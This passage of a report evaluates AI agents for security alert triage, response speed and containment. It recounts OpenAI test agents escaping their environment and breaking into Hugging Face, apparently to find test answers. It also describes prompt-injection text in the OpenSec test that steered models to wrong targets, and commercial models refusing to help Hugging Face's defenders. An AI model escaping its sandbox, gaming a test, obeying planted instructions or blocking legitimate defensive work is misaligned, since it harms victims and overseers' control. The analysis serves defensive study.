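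Begimher and colleagues compare their agent with second-tier human analysts, who they say catch about 85–90% of attacks and close 70–80% of harmless alerts. If those figures are right, the agent catches more attacks than the analysts and creates about as much needless work. But the comparison is weak, because no analyst worked through the 794 cases and the only source given for the human rates is "SOC operational data". Recall, the share of attacks caught, is particularly hard to measure from such data, because a SOC that closes an alert about a real attack often never finds out.

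The larger limitation is that the testers evaluated only one agent, their own, on one kind of log. They had not released the cases when they published, so outsiders could not repeat the test or run a competing agent on it.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Attacks caused 60% of the alerts in SIR-Bench. The agent escalated 546 alerts, of which 461 were real attacks, a precision of 84%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, so the same agent would have much lower precision in a queue with a much lower base rate.

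Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and 100 of them come from real attacks, a base rate of 1%. If the agent keeps its reported rates, it escalates about 97 of the attacks and closes 3. It also closes 73.4% of the 9,900 harmless alerts and escalates the other 2,633 or so. Analysts then receive about 2,730 alerts, of which 97 are real attacks. Precision has fallen to 3.6%, or about one real attack in every 28 escalated alerts, even though the agent's error rates on real and harmless alerts have not changed.

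| Base rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Needless escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,855 | 145 | 1,330 | 78% |
| 10% | 971 | 29 | 2,394 | 29% |
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 2,633 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 or 1 | 2,657 | 0.4% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to assume that if a system catches 97% of attacks, anything it flags is 97% likely to be an attack. Axelsson concluded that a system's false alarm rate limits its usefulness far more than its detection rate does. The same is true of Amazon's agent. Catching all 100 attacks would raise its precision only from 3.6% to 3.7%. For half of its escalations to be real attacks, the agent would have to close about 99% of harmless alerts.

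It takes a large test to show that an agent rarely escalates harmless alerts. GPT-5 escalated none of the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, but an agent that wrongly escalates 3.7% of harmless alerts would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. If 1% of alerts were malicious, only about 21% of that agent's escalations would be correct.

Begimher and colleagues call the share of harmless alerts their agent closes a proxy for precision. This holds only while the mix of alerts stays the same, and the mix varies widely. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the base rate was far below 0.1%. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, analysed 74,909 alerts from a working SOC and found that analysts had judged 50.3% of them to be threats. They attribute the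 high share to the SIEM, which had already filtered the raw network traffic. For the preceding 270 days in the same data, they put the share at 14%. A SOC has to estimate its own base rate before it can use a vendor's percentages to estimate its workload.

An agent with low precision can still be useful. In the 1% example, it removes 73% of the 10,000 alerts that analysts would otherwise face, but misses three attacks. At the rates Amazon gives, human analysts would miss 10 to 15 of the 100 attacks and pass on 2,000 to 3,000 harmless alerts, so their precision would be about as low. Many SOCs also leave a large part of the queue unread, so they miss any real attacks in it.

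The analysts who receive the agent's escalations also miss some attacks. If they recognise 90% of the 97 attacks the agent escalates, about 87 of the original 100 are caught. Low precision becomes more serious if the agent acts on its own verdicts. An agent that disabled an account for every escalated alert would lock out 27 legitimate users for every attacker.

### Agents that have to find the evidence

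The arithmetic above assumes that an agent catches 97% of attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues found that no agent built on a standard design came near that. They took four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and replayed it through a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would have at the time. In their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, an agent starts with one of these alerts and no other information. It can query the SIEM, for example to find other events involving the same address or similar alerts on the same machine, and must then escalate or close the alert. The researchers used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

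They compared five ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025:

- a single pass with up to three queries
- a ReAct loop with up to five queries
- three separate ReAct investigations, with a majority vote on the verdict
- an investigation followed by a critique and revision of its own conclusion
- an investigation followed by a list of checking questions, which the agent writes and answers itself

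The single pass did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. The fifth design did worst, missing 70.2%, although it used more than six times as many tokens as the single pass. In both designs that reviewed their own work, the review introduced more errors than it corrected.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. The single-pass agent missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, but its accuracy works out at about 93% because it almost never escalated a harmless one. Closing every alert would have scored 82%. The share of alerts sent to analysts would have been just as misleading. The majority vote sent them only 8.5% of the alerts, the smallest share of the five, but missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

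The agents often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one agent, but only 32 were caught by all five. All five agents had the same model, tools and alerts, so many of the missed attacks must have been detectable. Whether an agent caught one depended heavily on how it happened to investigate.

### Treating an empty search as evidence of innocence

Tsegai and colleagues recorded every query in all 6,235 investigations and found that an agent's verdict on a real attack depended strongly on whether any of its queries had returned a record. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its queries returned no records and 30.3% when at least one query did. For the single-pass agent, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Each of the other four designs dismissed at least 88% of attacks when it found no records.

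An empty result shows only that nothing matched that query. Suppose the agent investigating Hanna's account had searched the mailbox log for "Hanna", but the log identified people by employee number. The search would have found nothing, and the agent could have written "no suspicious mailbox changes" in its summary. A busy analyst would have taken this as a finding, with no reason to doubt it. The right conclusion would have been that the agent did not yet know whether anyone had changed the mailbox.

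In this benchmark, an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18%) came from the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample, so the agents would have done no worse by closing the same number of alerts at random. An empty search can be good evidence if the query is right and the logs are complete.

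More searching did not reliably help, because an agent that kept searching often got more empty results. The ReAct agent escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its queries came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The agents also took no more care before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. They made roughly as many queries in both cases, and in four of the five designs the queries returned fewer records before a dismissal.

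These are correlations, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise. Tsegai and colleagues offer the harmless alerts as a control, but it is a weak one because the agents dismissed nearly all of those alerts anyway. That left little room for an empty search to change the dismissal rate, which moved by at most 2.8 percentage points. A comparison between two designs is more persuasive. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both agents found records, the single-pass agent escalated 85 and the ReAct agent a similar number, 79. The ReAct agent did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

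Empty searches also cannot explain all the missed attacks. In 391 of the 602 misses, at least one query had returned records, and the agent either fetched the wrong records or misread the right ones.

When evidence is missing, an agent can escalate an alert instead of closing it, as Amazon's agent often did. When the logs did not cover what had happened inside a server, it still caught 96.3% of attacks, but it did so by escalating more than half of the harmless alerts as well. A SOC can ask a vendor whether its agent closes real attacks or escalates harmless alerts when a log source stops sending data, and can test the answer by switching off a source in a trial.

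### How much weight ALERT-BENCH can bear

GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when the study appeared, and much stronger models were on sale. A newer model might well write better queries and draw fewer conclusions from those that return nothing. But the model's age cannot explain all the misses, because GPT-4.1 did far better with instructions and an evidence record from AIDA, the researchers' own design. In a further test on 300 of the alerts, a single GPT-4.1 agent using both caught 50 of 54 attacks. In the instructions, the researchers warn the model that a missed attack is worse than a needless escalation and that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless. The complete AIDA system missed 3.1% of attacks on the full sample. The researchers had adjusted its instructions on other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped.

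The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scanning a web server: 126 from guessing the addresses of hidden pages and 94 from looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Anyone with a public website gets scanned constantly, and most scans don't lead to a break-in. An experienced analyst might agree that one of these alerts came from an attacker and still reasonably close it, because nothing suggested that the attacker had got in. ALERT-BENCH would count that as a missed attack. Only two alerts came from the intruder gaining administrator rights on a machine, which every SOC would want to know about.

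Two of the SIEM's rules, both concerning web-server errors, raised 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line playbook that escalated everything from those two rules would therefore have caught 97.8% of attacks with no needless escalations, beating every agent in the study, including AIDA. The playbook would be unreliable in practice, because broken links and mistyped addresses routinely cause similar errors on real websites. The sample contains no such false alarms, so the benchmark barely tests the hardest part of triage, which is telling an attack from a harmless event that triggers the same rule.

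The 40.4% is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous intrusions an agent would miss at a real company. The finding about empty searches is more likely to apply there, because every SOC has gaps in its logs and every agent sometimes writes a bad query.

### What vendors' accuracy figures count

Vectra AI points out that no benchmark yet compares the commercial products with each other. Buyers have only the sellers' figures, which measure very different things. The table lists some of them alongside results from researchers who were not testing a product.

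| Claim | What it counts | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Simbian: 95% accuracy with real customers | Unclear | Nobody outside the company, as far as is known |
| Microsoft: custom agents investigate 75% of its incidents autonomously | How much work the agents do, whether or not they are right | Microsoft |
| Amazon: 97.1% of attacks detected | Recall on simulated cloud cases, 60% of them attacks | The Amazon team that tested its own agent |
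| Jajodia and colleagues: 98% for GPT-5 | Accuracy on 100 alerts, half of them attacks, with the evidence supplied | University and government researchers |
| Tsegai and colleagues: 59.6% for the best of five standard designs | Recall on 225 attack alerts, nearly all from web scanning, with the agent searching for evidence | Researchers at two universities and Google, which sells a SOC agent |

The 98% and 59.6% figures are compatible because they come from different models on different attacks, and one measures accuracy while the other measures recall. Citing only one of them can make agents look good or bad.

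Some claims about triage accuracy rest on very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent, compared with 75% recall for a set of fixed rules, and concludes that such agents can reduce missed detections. The test used six invented alerts, and one of them accounted for the whole difference in recall.

Customers report more mixed results than vendors do. In the vendor-commissioned survey that Vectra AI cites, 30% of teams already using AI in the SOC said its verdicts matched experienced analysts' at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put agreement at 70–89%, and 22% put it at 50–69%. These are the teams' own estimates, and the survey's sponsor had no obvious interest in low figures.

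Agreement with analysts, a natural measure for customers, has the same flaw as accuracy. If analysts close 95 of every 100 alerts, an agent that closes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Analysts can also be wrong, or rely on the same clues as the agent. In the data that Ghifiardi and Rachman studied, the category the SIEM gave an alert predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that merely copied the category would agree with those analysts nearly all the time and add nothing. The SIEM's categories may be excellent, but past verdicts may also have shaped them, a risk that Ghifiardi and Rachman say a SOC should check before relying on them.

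To measure an agent's recall, a SOC has to look for attacks among the alerts the agent closed, which means checking many alerts when attacks are rare. In the example with 100 attacks in 10,000 alerts, the agent closes about 7,270 alerts, and three of them are real attacks. An analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding one. This may partly explain why only a quarter of teams in Bromiley's survey tracked recall. It takes less work to stage known attacks on the company's own systems and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent escalates, but this will overstate recall if the staged attacks are easier to spot than real ones.

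## Speed: how much time agents save and when it matters

A correct verdict is of little use if the attacker has already stolen the data. Vendors of SOC agents promise a faster response, but agents shorten some of the waits in a response much more than others.

### From the alert to containment

Four intervals pass between an alert and containment:

- **Waiting:** the alert sits in the queue until a person or an agent looks at it.
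- **Investigation:** the person or agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict.
- **Approval:** somebody with the authority to do so agrees to the proposed action.
- **Execution:** the action takes effect, for example when the laptop loses its network connection.

An attacker may also have been active for minutes or months before the first alert. An agent that starts work when an alert arrives can't shorten that period.

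In this invented example, an alert waits 40 minutes, an analyst investigates it for 20, and a manager takes 10 to approve disconnecting a server. Disconnecting it takes a few seconds, which the example leaves out. The company then buys an agent that starts on each alert immediately and reaches a verdict within a minute.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and investigation | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
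| Approval | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 70 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Approval as a share of the total | 14% | 91% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a 98% cut in the time to a verdict, but the time to containment has fallen by 84%. Even an agent that reached a verdict instantly would save only one more minute.

Most of the saving comes from removing the queue. An agent as slow as the analyst would still cut the total from 70 minutes to 30, because it can start on every alert as it arrives. A SOC can therefore use a slower, more thorough agent and keep most of the saving. CORTEX, for example, took two and a half minutes per alert, which would add little to the total.

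Approval may also take longer with an agent, because the manager may be the first person to look at the case. An analyst who has investigated an alert by hand can answer the manager's questions. If checking the agent's work raises approval time to 25 minutes, the total is 26 minutes. At night, it may take longer still, because the manager may have to wake up and get to a laptop first.

The agent's escalations can also form a new queue. If 1% of alerts are real attacks, Amazon's agent would escalate about 2,730 out of 10,000 alerts, and people would need about 455 hours to review them at ten minutes each. Investigating all 10,000 by hand at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, so the agent saves a lot of work, but a real attack may still wait behind dozens of harmless alerts.

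In the vendor-commissioned survey that Vectra AI cites, 57% of teams using AI in the SOC had a person review every verdict before closing the alert. Another 30% let the AI take low-risk actions by itself, and the remaining 13% also let it take medium-risk ones.

### How fast attackers spread

Security companies usually measure attackers' speed by breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first lateral movement. Two vendors published average breakout times for 2025. CrowdStrike's yearly threat report (2026) gives an average for criminal groups, and *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) draws on thousands of incidents investigated by ReliaQuest, its authors' employer.

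| | CrowdStrike | ReliaQuest |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time, 2025 | 29 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Fast data theft | Began within 4 minutes of first access in one intrusion | 6 minutes in the fastest case |
| Reported change in the average since 2024 | "65% increase in speed" | 29% less time |

The two changes are closer than they look, because CrowdStrike reports an increase in speed while ReliaQuest reports a reduction in time. Both imply an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so CrowdStrike's average fell by about 40%.

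Both averages come from the companies' private case files, so outsiders can't check them, and both companies sell faster response. But the averages roughly agree, so half an hour is a reasonable estimate for the kinds of intrusion these companies see. It covers only intruders who spread beyond the first machine, because an attack that ends there has no breakout time.

Comparing breakout time with a SOC's response time requires measuring both from the same moment. Suppose the alert in the invented example arrives 15 minutes after the intruder's first access. Without the agent, containment comes 85 minutes after access, long after the average breakout. With the agent, it comes 26 minutes after access, slightly ahead of both averages.

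Even so, the SOC could be too late for most attacks. Ten hypothetical intrusions with breakout times of 4, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 126 minutes have an average of 29 minutes, but a SOC that needs 26 minutes would stop only three of them before they spread. If the agent acted without approval, containment would come after 16 minutes and the SOC would stop five. Stopping the other five would require an earlier alert or better prevention, because they spread before the alert arrives or just as it does. The real distribution may be quite different, and we cannot tell from an average alone how many attacks a given response time would stop.

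An agent that needs a minute to reach a verdict is too slow for a 27-second breakout, even if it can act without approval. Against attacks this fast, the SOC has to rely on defences already in place, such as login keys that attackers cannot phish, or limits on where an administrator's password works. Feminella and Keyes recommend both. They also advise using automated playbooks to disable accounts or isolate machines when a threat is clear, which is sensible but doesn't require an agent to decide what to do.

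ReliaQuest's fastest breakout took 27 minutes in 2024, according to its announcement of that year's figures, and 4 minutes in 2025. Feminella and Keyes call this an 85% acceleration and manual triage "a losing battle", but they are comparing two single incidents. A record doesn't show how common such fast attacks are, and it tends to fall as a company sees more intrusions, even if attackers in general are no faster. The average breakout time is better evidence that a 40-minute queue is too long. Neither figure shows that every action has to happen without approval, because that also depends on the damage a wrong action would do.

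Some attacks do harm without any lateral movement. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. In Hanna's case, the intruder authorised the outside app five minutes after signing in and created the forwarding rule four minutes later. If an agent had taken one minute from that point and approval had taken another ten, the intruder's session would have ended at 10:02. That would have been too late to keep the first invoices private but probably early enough to prevent a fraudulent payment.

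At the other extreme, Feminella and Keyes describe state-backed intruders who stay in a network for months. Responding to an alert an hour sooner makes little difference if the intruder has gone months without triggering one. A thorough search helps the SOC more, but agents did badly at this in the hunting benchmark.

### Time savings as vendors report them

ReliaQuest makes some of the most dramatic claims. Its *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) says that organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within 4 minutes, compared with "up to 16 hours" by hand. Neither the announcement nor the summary by Feminella and Keyes explains how the company measured these times.

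The comparison is also uneven because Feminella and Keyes give the 4 minutes as an average, while "up to 16 hours" describes the slow end of manual work. A year earlier, ReliaQuest announced times of "as little as 3 minutes" with automated workflows and 6.3 hours without them. Analysts are unlikely to have become more than twice as slow in a year, so the two manual figures probably measure different things.

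Even if the method were clear, such figures would not isolate the effect of agents. "AI and automation" includes playbooks, which can disable an account in seconds without a language model. Customers who automate containment may also be better organised than those who don't, and they probably automate the clearest cases first. ReliaQuest also does not report how many containments were wrong or how many attacks were missed.

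A buyer can get better evidence from a trial that randomly assigns each alert to an analyst working alone or to one working with the agent. The trial should time each interval separately and include the time people spend checking the agent's work. It should also count wrong verdicts in both groups, because a test of speed alone would favour an agent that closed every alert immediately.

### What slowed the defenders in the Hugging Face attack

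The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a well-documented case of defenders facing AI agents. The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find answers to the test. Both companies therefore had to defend against the agents, and their own published accounts are the main evidence of how well they did.

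OpenAI's technical report and the shorter OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give most of this timeline:

| 2026 | The agents | The defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a server meant for installing software | Around this time, an OpenAI team observed the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
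| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server after gaining administrator rights on it | OpenAI took the server offline and closed the known routes |
| 8 July | Found a new way to the internet, a day after the tests resumed | OpenAI did not yet recognise the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, began stopping tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

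OpenAI took about a day after the 19 July alert to trace the activity and begin containing it, but by then the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days. A faster investigation of that alert could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days earlier.

The alert of 27 June is a different kind of failure. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the activity to a test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. The delay was in recognising that a known test had become dangerous, rather than in the investigation. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents later used a different weakness to get out.

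METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published an independent analysis in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and their report focuses on how the agents collaborated. Those dates exclude OpenAI's own detection and containment.

Hugging Face credits AI with helping it notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that language models triage the company's security telemetry and that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. But the company's fuller report of 27 July, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), says that several tools had produced signals and nobody had given the alerts a high enough priority or connected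 them during the attack. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up.

AI may therefore have detected the attack, but too late to stop it from spreading. The exact delay is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If so, the longest delay came after detection, which is hard to reconcile with the account of signals that nobody connected during the attack.

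The agents were persistent, but they spread through Hugging Face slowly enough that a person who had seen and understood the first serious alert would probably have had time to act. According to OpenAI's timeline, they ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July and expanded across several clusters, or groups of servers, on 12 July.

AI helped most clearly in working out what the attackers had done. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Language-model agents helped Hugging Face build the timeline, decode hidden commands and list the stolen credentials. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. This is its own estimate, with no manual reconstruction for comparison, but the number of actions makes a large saving plausible. The list also helps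 with containment, because a team can only revoke stolen credentials it knows about. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the attackers' encoding.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but their safety rules blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. Refusals also prevented Opus 4.7 from producing a report in SecRespond, and during an attack they delay the response. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model on their own servers also keeps stolen credentials inside the company during the investigation.

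Hugging Face also changed its staff alerts after the attackers spread over a weekend. A serious signal is now supposed to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

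## Containment: the cost of acting on a wrong verdict

An agent that can cut off an intruder within a minute can also cut off the payroll department by mistake. Whether it should act before anyone checks its verdict depends on how likely an attack is, what an attacker could do during the check, and how much harm the action would do if the verdict is wrong.

### What each action stops and whom it can harm

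| Action | What it stops | Who suffers if the verdict is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine from the network | Remote control of the machine, spread to other machines, theft of data over the network | The machine's user or, for a server, everyone who depends on it | One command, if the machine can still receive it |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins, even with the right password; sessions already open may last a while | The owner or, for an account that software uses, every program that signs in with it | One command for a person's account; programs may need a restart |
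| End an account's sessions | Use of a stolen session token; a thief who also has the password can sign in again | The owner, who has to sign in again and may lose unsaved work | Nothing to undo |
| Block a domain | Traffic between the company and that internet address | Everyone at the company who needs a legitimate site there | Removing the entry; orders or messages may have gone missing meanwhile |
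| Quarantine a file | That file from running | Anyone whose software needs the file | Restoring the file, if the machine still works |
| Shut down a server | Everything on it, including the attacker's programs | All users of the service; investigators also lose what was in the server's memory | A restart, which can take minutes or hours |

The harm an action can do depends on its target. Isolating the finance laptop keeps one employee from working until somebody reconnects it, but isolating a domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a Windows network, can keep a whole company from signing in. e2e-assure, a firm that sells security monitoring, therefore decides how much an agent may do on its own by type of action, and usually lets it quarantine a single workstation and tell people afterwards. The firm warns that one wrong containment of an important production system could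 set a customer's AI programme back by years, because the operations team would stop trusting it.

An agent may also not know what a machine is for. Sophos, another vendor, warns that shutting down a compromised server at the wrong time may be technically correct and still devastate revenue. It argues that AI can suggest containment but can't understand the consequences for the business. That is probably too strong, because an agent that can look up which servers handle payments and when the payroll runs can take both into account. But somebody has to write that information down and keep it current, and the approved-programs list from the finance laptop example shows how easily such records go out of date.

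### How far an action can be undone

One command cancels most of the actions in the table, but the disruption they cause can last much longer. Railway, a company that runs other firms' software in the cloud, kept part of its own system on Google Cloud, and Google suspended its account on the evening of 19 May 2026. Khanduri and De Arkland say in Railway's report on the outage that the company found the cause at 22:19 UTC, filed an emergency ticket at 22:22 and had its account back at 22:29. But the machines in the account were still stopped, and their disks were unreachable.

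Full service returned at 07:58 the next morning, according to webhosting.today (2026). Railway's servers outside Google had kept running all night, but customers couldn't reach them because the connection depended on the suspended account. InfoQ (2026) quotes one customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Google reversed the suspension in seven minutes, but Railway needed another nine and a half hours to restore its service.

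Railway reported only that an automated action affecting many accounts had incorrectly flagged its account. Google had given no public reason when InfoQ covered the outage, so the suspension may not have been a security measure, and nothing shows that AI was involved. Wrongly containing a server would cause the same kind of disruption. Estimates of the harm from a mistake should include the time until people can work again, which may be far longer than the time it takes to reverse the command.

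### When to act before a review

Suppose an agent suspects an attack on a machine, and a person will be free to review the case soon. The agent can contain the machine now or wait for the review. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage an attacker would do during the wait, and *W* the harm done by containing a healthy machine.

If the agent acts now, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it waits, there is a real attack with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *D*. Acting now is cheaper when

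(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Containing a machine that really is under attack also disrupts somebody's work. This disruption doesn't affect the comparison, because the reviewer would order the same containment a little later.

The table applies the rule to two invented cases, a laptop and a payments server, and to two variations on the second.

| Case | *W* | *D* | Act now if *p* exceeds |
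|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Shut down a payments server | $500,000 | $200,000 | 71% |
| Shut down the payments server when nobody can review until morning | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | 20% |
| Only block the payments server's traffic to one unfamiliar address | $5,000 | $150,000 | 3% |

An agent that puts the chance of an attack at 50% should isolate a laptop immediately but leave a payments server running until a person has reviewed the case. If the agent isolates laptops whenever the chance of an attack is at least 1%, nearly all the laptops it isolates could be healthy and the policy could still be worthwhile.

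The threshold for the server depends heavily on how long the review takes, because an attacker can do more damage overnight than in ten minutes. A SOC with someone awake to answer can therefore let its agent wait more often. The agent may also have options other than shutting down the server or doing nothing, as the last row shows. Blocking one address would prevent $150,000 of the $200,000 in damage, but a mistaken block would cost so little that the agent can act on weak evidence while the server keeps taking payments.

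The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. A language model can write "90% confident" about any verdict, but the number is useful only if about nine in ten such verdicts have turned out to be right. The base rate also affects *p*. If 1% of alerts come from real attacks, about 3.6% of the alerts that Amazon's agent escalates would be real, which is above the laptop threshold. Suppose every alert concerned a laptop like the one in the table and the agent isolated all of the roughly 2,730 it escalated. The 2,633 mistakes would cost about $527,000, and acting early on 97 attacks would save $1.94 million.

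If only 0.1% of alerts come from real attacks, the mistakes cost about $531,000 and the saving falls to about $194,000, so acting immediately saves money overall only at the higher base rate. Even at that rate, the $200 excludes the harm done when employees who repeatedly and wrongly lose the use of their laptops start to ignore or evade the security team.

The rule also assumes that the review is correct. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten, and an uncontained attack on the payments server costs $2,000,000, waiting costs another $200,000 on average when the attack is real. This weakens the case for waiting and lowers the threshold from 71% to 56%, unless the same reviewers would also have undone the agent's containment.

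*D* must also include only the damage that acting now would prevent. In Hanna's case, ending her sessions and resetting her password would leave the thief's app reading her mail, so *D* for those actions is smaller than it looks. Finally, *p* has to be the probability that this particular machine or account is the right target, because an agent can be certain that an attack is under way and still isolate the wrong server.

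### How models behaved with containment tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests how often models choose the wrong target when they can act freely. Each episode simulates an attack that starts with a phishing email. The attacker then uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker but has to keep to this sequence. The attack continues while the defending model investigates, unless that model contains it.

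The defender has 15 steps. At each one it can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account, or submit a report and finish. A program compares the actions with a list of correct targets, and a model that recommends isolating a machine in its report but never isolates it gets no credit for containment.

The first four models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2, with 40 episodes each. They contained something in 62.5–100% of episodes and took at least one wrong action in 45–82.5%. In February, an updated post by Barnes (2026) added four more models, which widened the ranges to 52.5–100% and 45–97.5%. The fourth column below is calculated from his reported ratio of wrong to correct actions.

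| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Share of containment actions that were correct | Share of actions taken after fetching trusted evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 | 37 | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 of 40 | 39 | 56% | 63% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 of 40 | 26 | 70% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 of 40 | 23 | 69% | 43% |
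| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 of 40 | 18 | 69% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 of 40 | 33 | 69% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 of 40 | 24 | 83% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 of 40 | 18 | 59% | 27% |

Every episode included a real attack, so the third column counts episodes in which the model contained a wrong target, often along with the right one. Barnes's opening description of these as episodes the models "should have left alone" is therefore misleading. The test does not measure how often a model would contain something when there was no attack.

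Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint than most models, but part of that restraint was inaction. In 15 of its 40 episodes it investigated, wrote a report and contained nothing, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. It took a wrong action in 18 of the 25 episodes where it did act (72%). GPT-5.2 Codex did better by the same measure, with wrong actions in 24 of 39 episodes (62%). A model that never contained anything would have a perfect score for avoiding wrong actions.

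The results look less alarming when counted by action, since between 56% and 83% of containment actions hit a correct target. That is far above the 1% threshold for the laptop, but only GPT-5.2 Codex and, barely, Sonnet 4.6 exceed the 71% threshold for the payments server. The figures would be lower in a real queue, where many of the agent's alerts would be harmless.

Five of the eight models took most of their actions before fetching any trusted evidence that mentioned the target. GPT-5.2 typically took its first containment action at the fourth step. Barnes considers checking before acting the most important measure, because a model that acts without checking will eventually be wrong, even if it has been right so far. This is sensible, but his results suggest that fetching evidence is not enough, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 checked most often and still took a wrong action in almost every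 episode. The measure records only whether a model had retrieved logs about the target, not whether those logs supported the action.

GPT-5.2 repeatedly made two kinds of mistake: it isolated the machine associated with lateral movement, and it blocked harmless domains with names such as "billing" and "hr-portal". Barnes believes the model acted on a general expectation about what attackers target. Blocking the billing domain is hard to defend, but some experienced responders might isolate a machine that the attacker is likely to reach next. OpenSec may therefore count some reasonable actions as wrong because its list of correct targets is narrow.

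The evidence in every episode also contained prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Barnes counted a violation when a model took an action that named something from the planted text, such as a domain mentioned nowhere else. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7.5% of episodes. Text that looked like ordinary SOC material, such as a fake security advisory or a forged log entry, worked in 15% of episodes for three of the models and in 45% for Opus 4.6. More elaborate attempts that used several steps or languages worked in up to 15%. An attacker can therefore cause an agent to act on the wrong target, and the agent can also do so through its own mistake.

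Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the test's score, which adds 1 point for each correct containment and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong one. By the threshold rule, and ignoring a small penalty for each step, a model gains by acting on any target that is more than one-third likely to be correct. The penalty for wrong containments is capped at 1 point per type of action, so wrong isolations after the second lose no more points. Failing to contain the attack carries no penalty either. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes, took a wrong action in 70% and submitted a report in only 25%. Barnes concludes that the score works for measurement but not yet for training. A SOC that tunes its own agent faces the same problem, because the reward sets a threshold for action even if nobody chose one.

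### How far to trust the OpenSec figures

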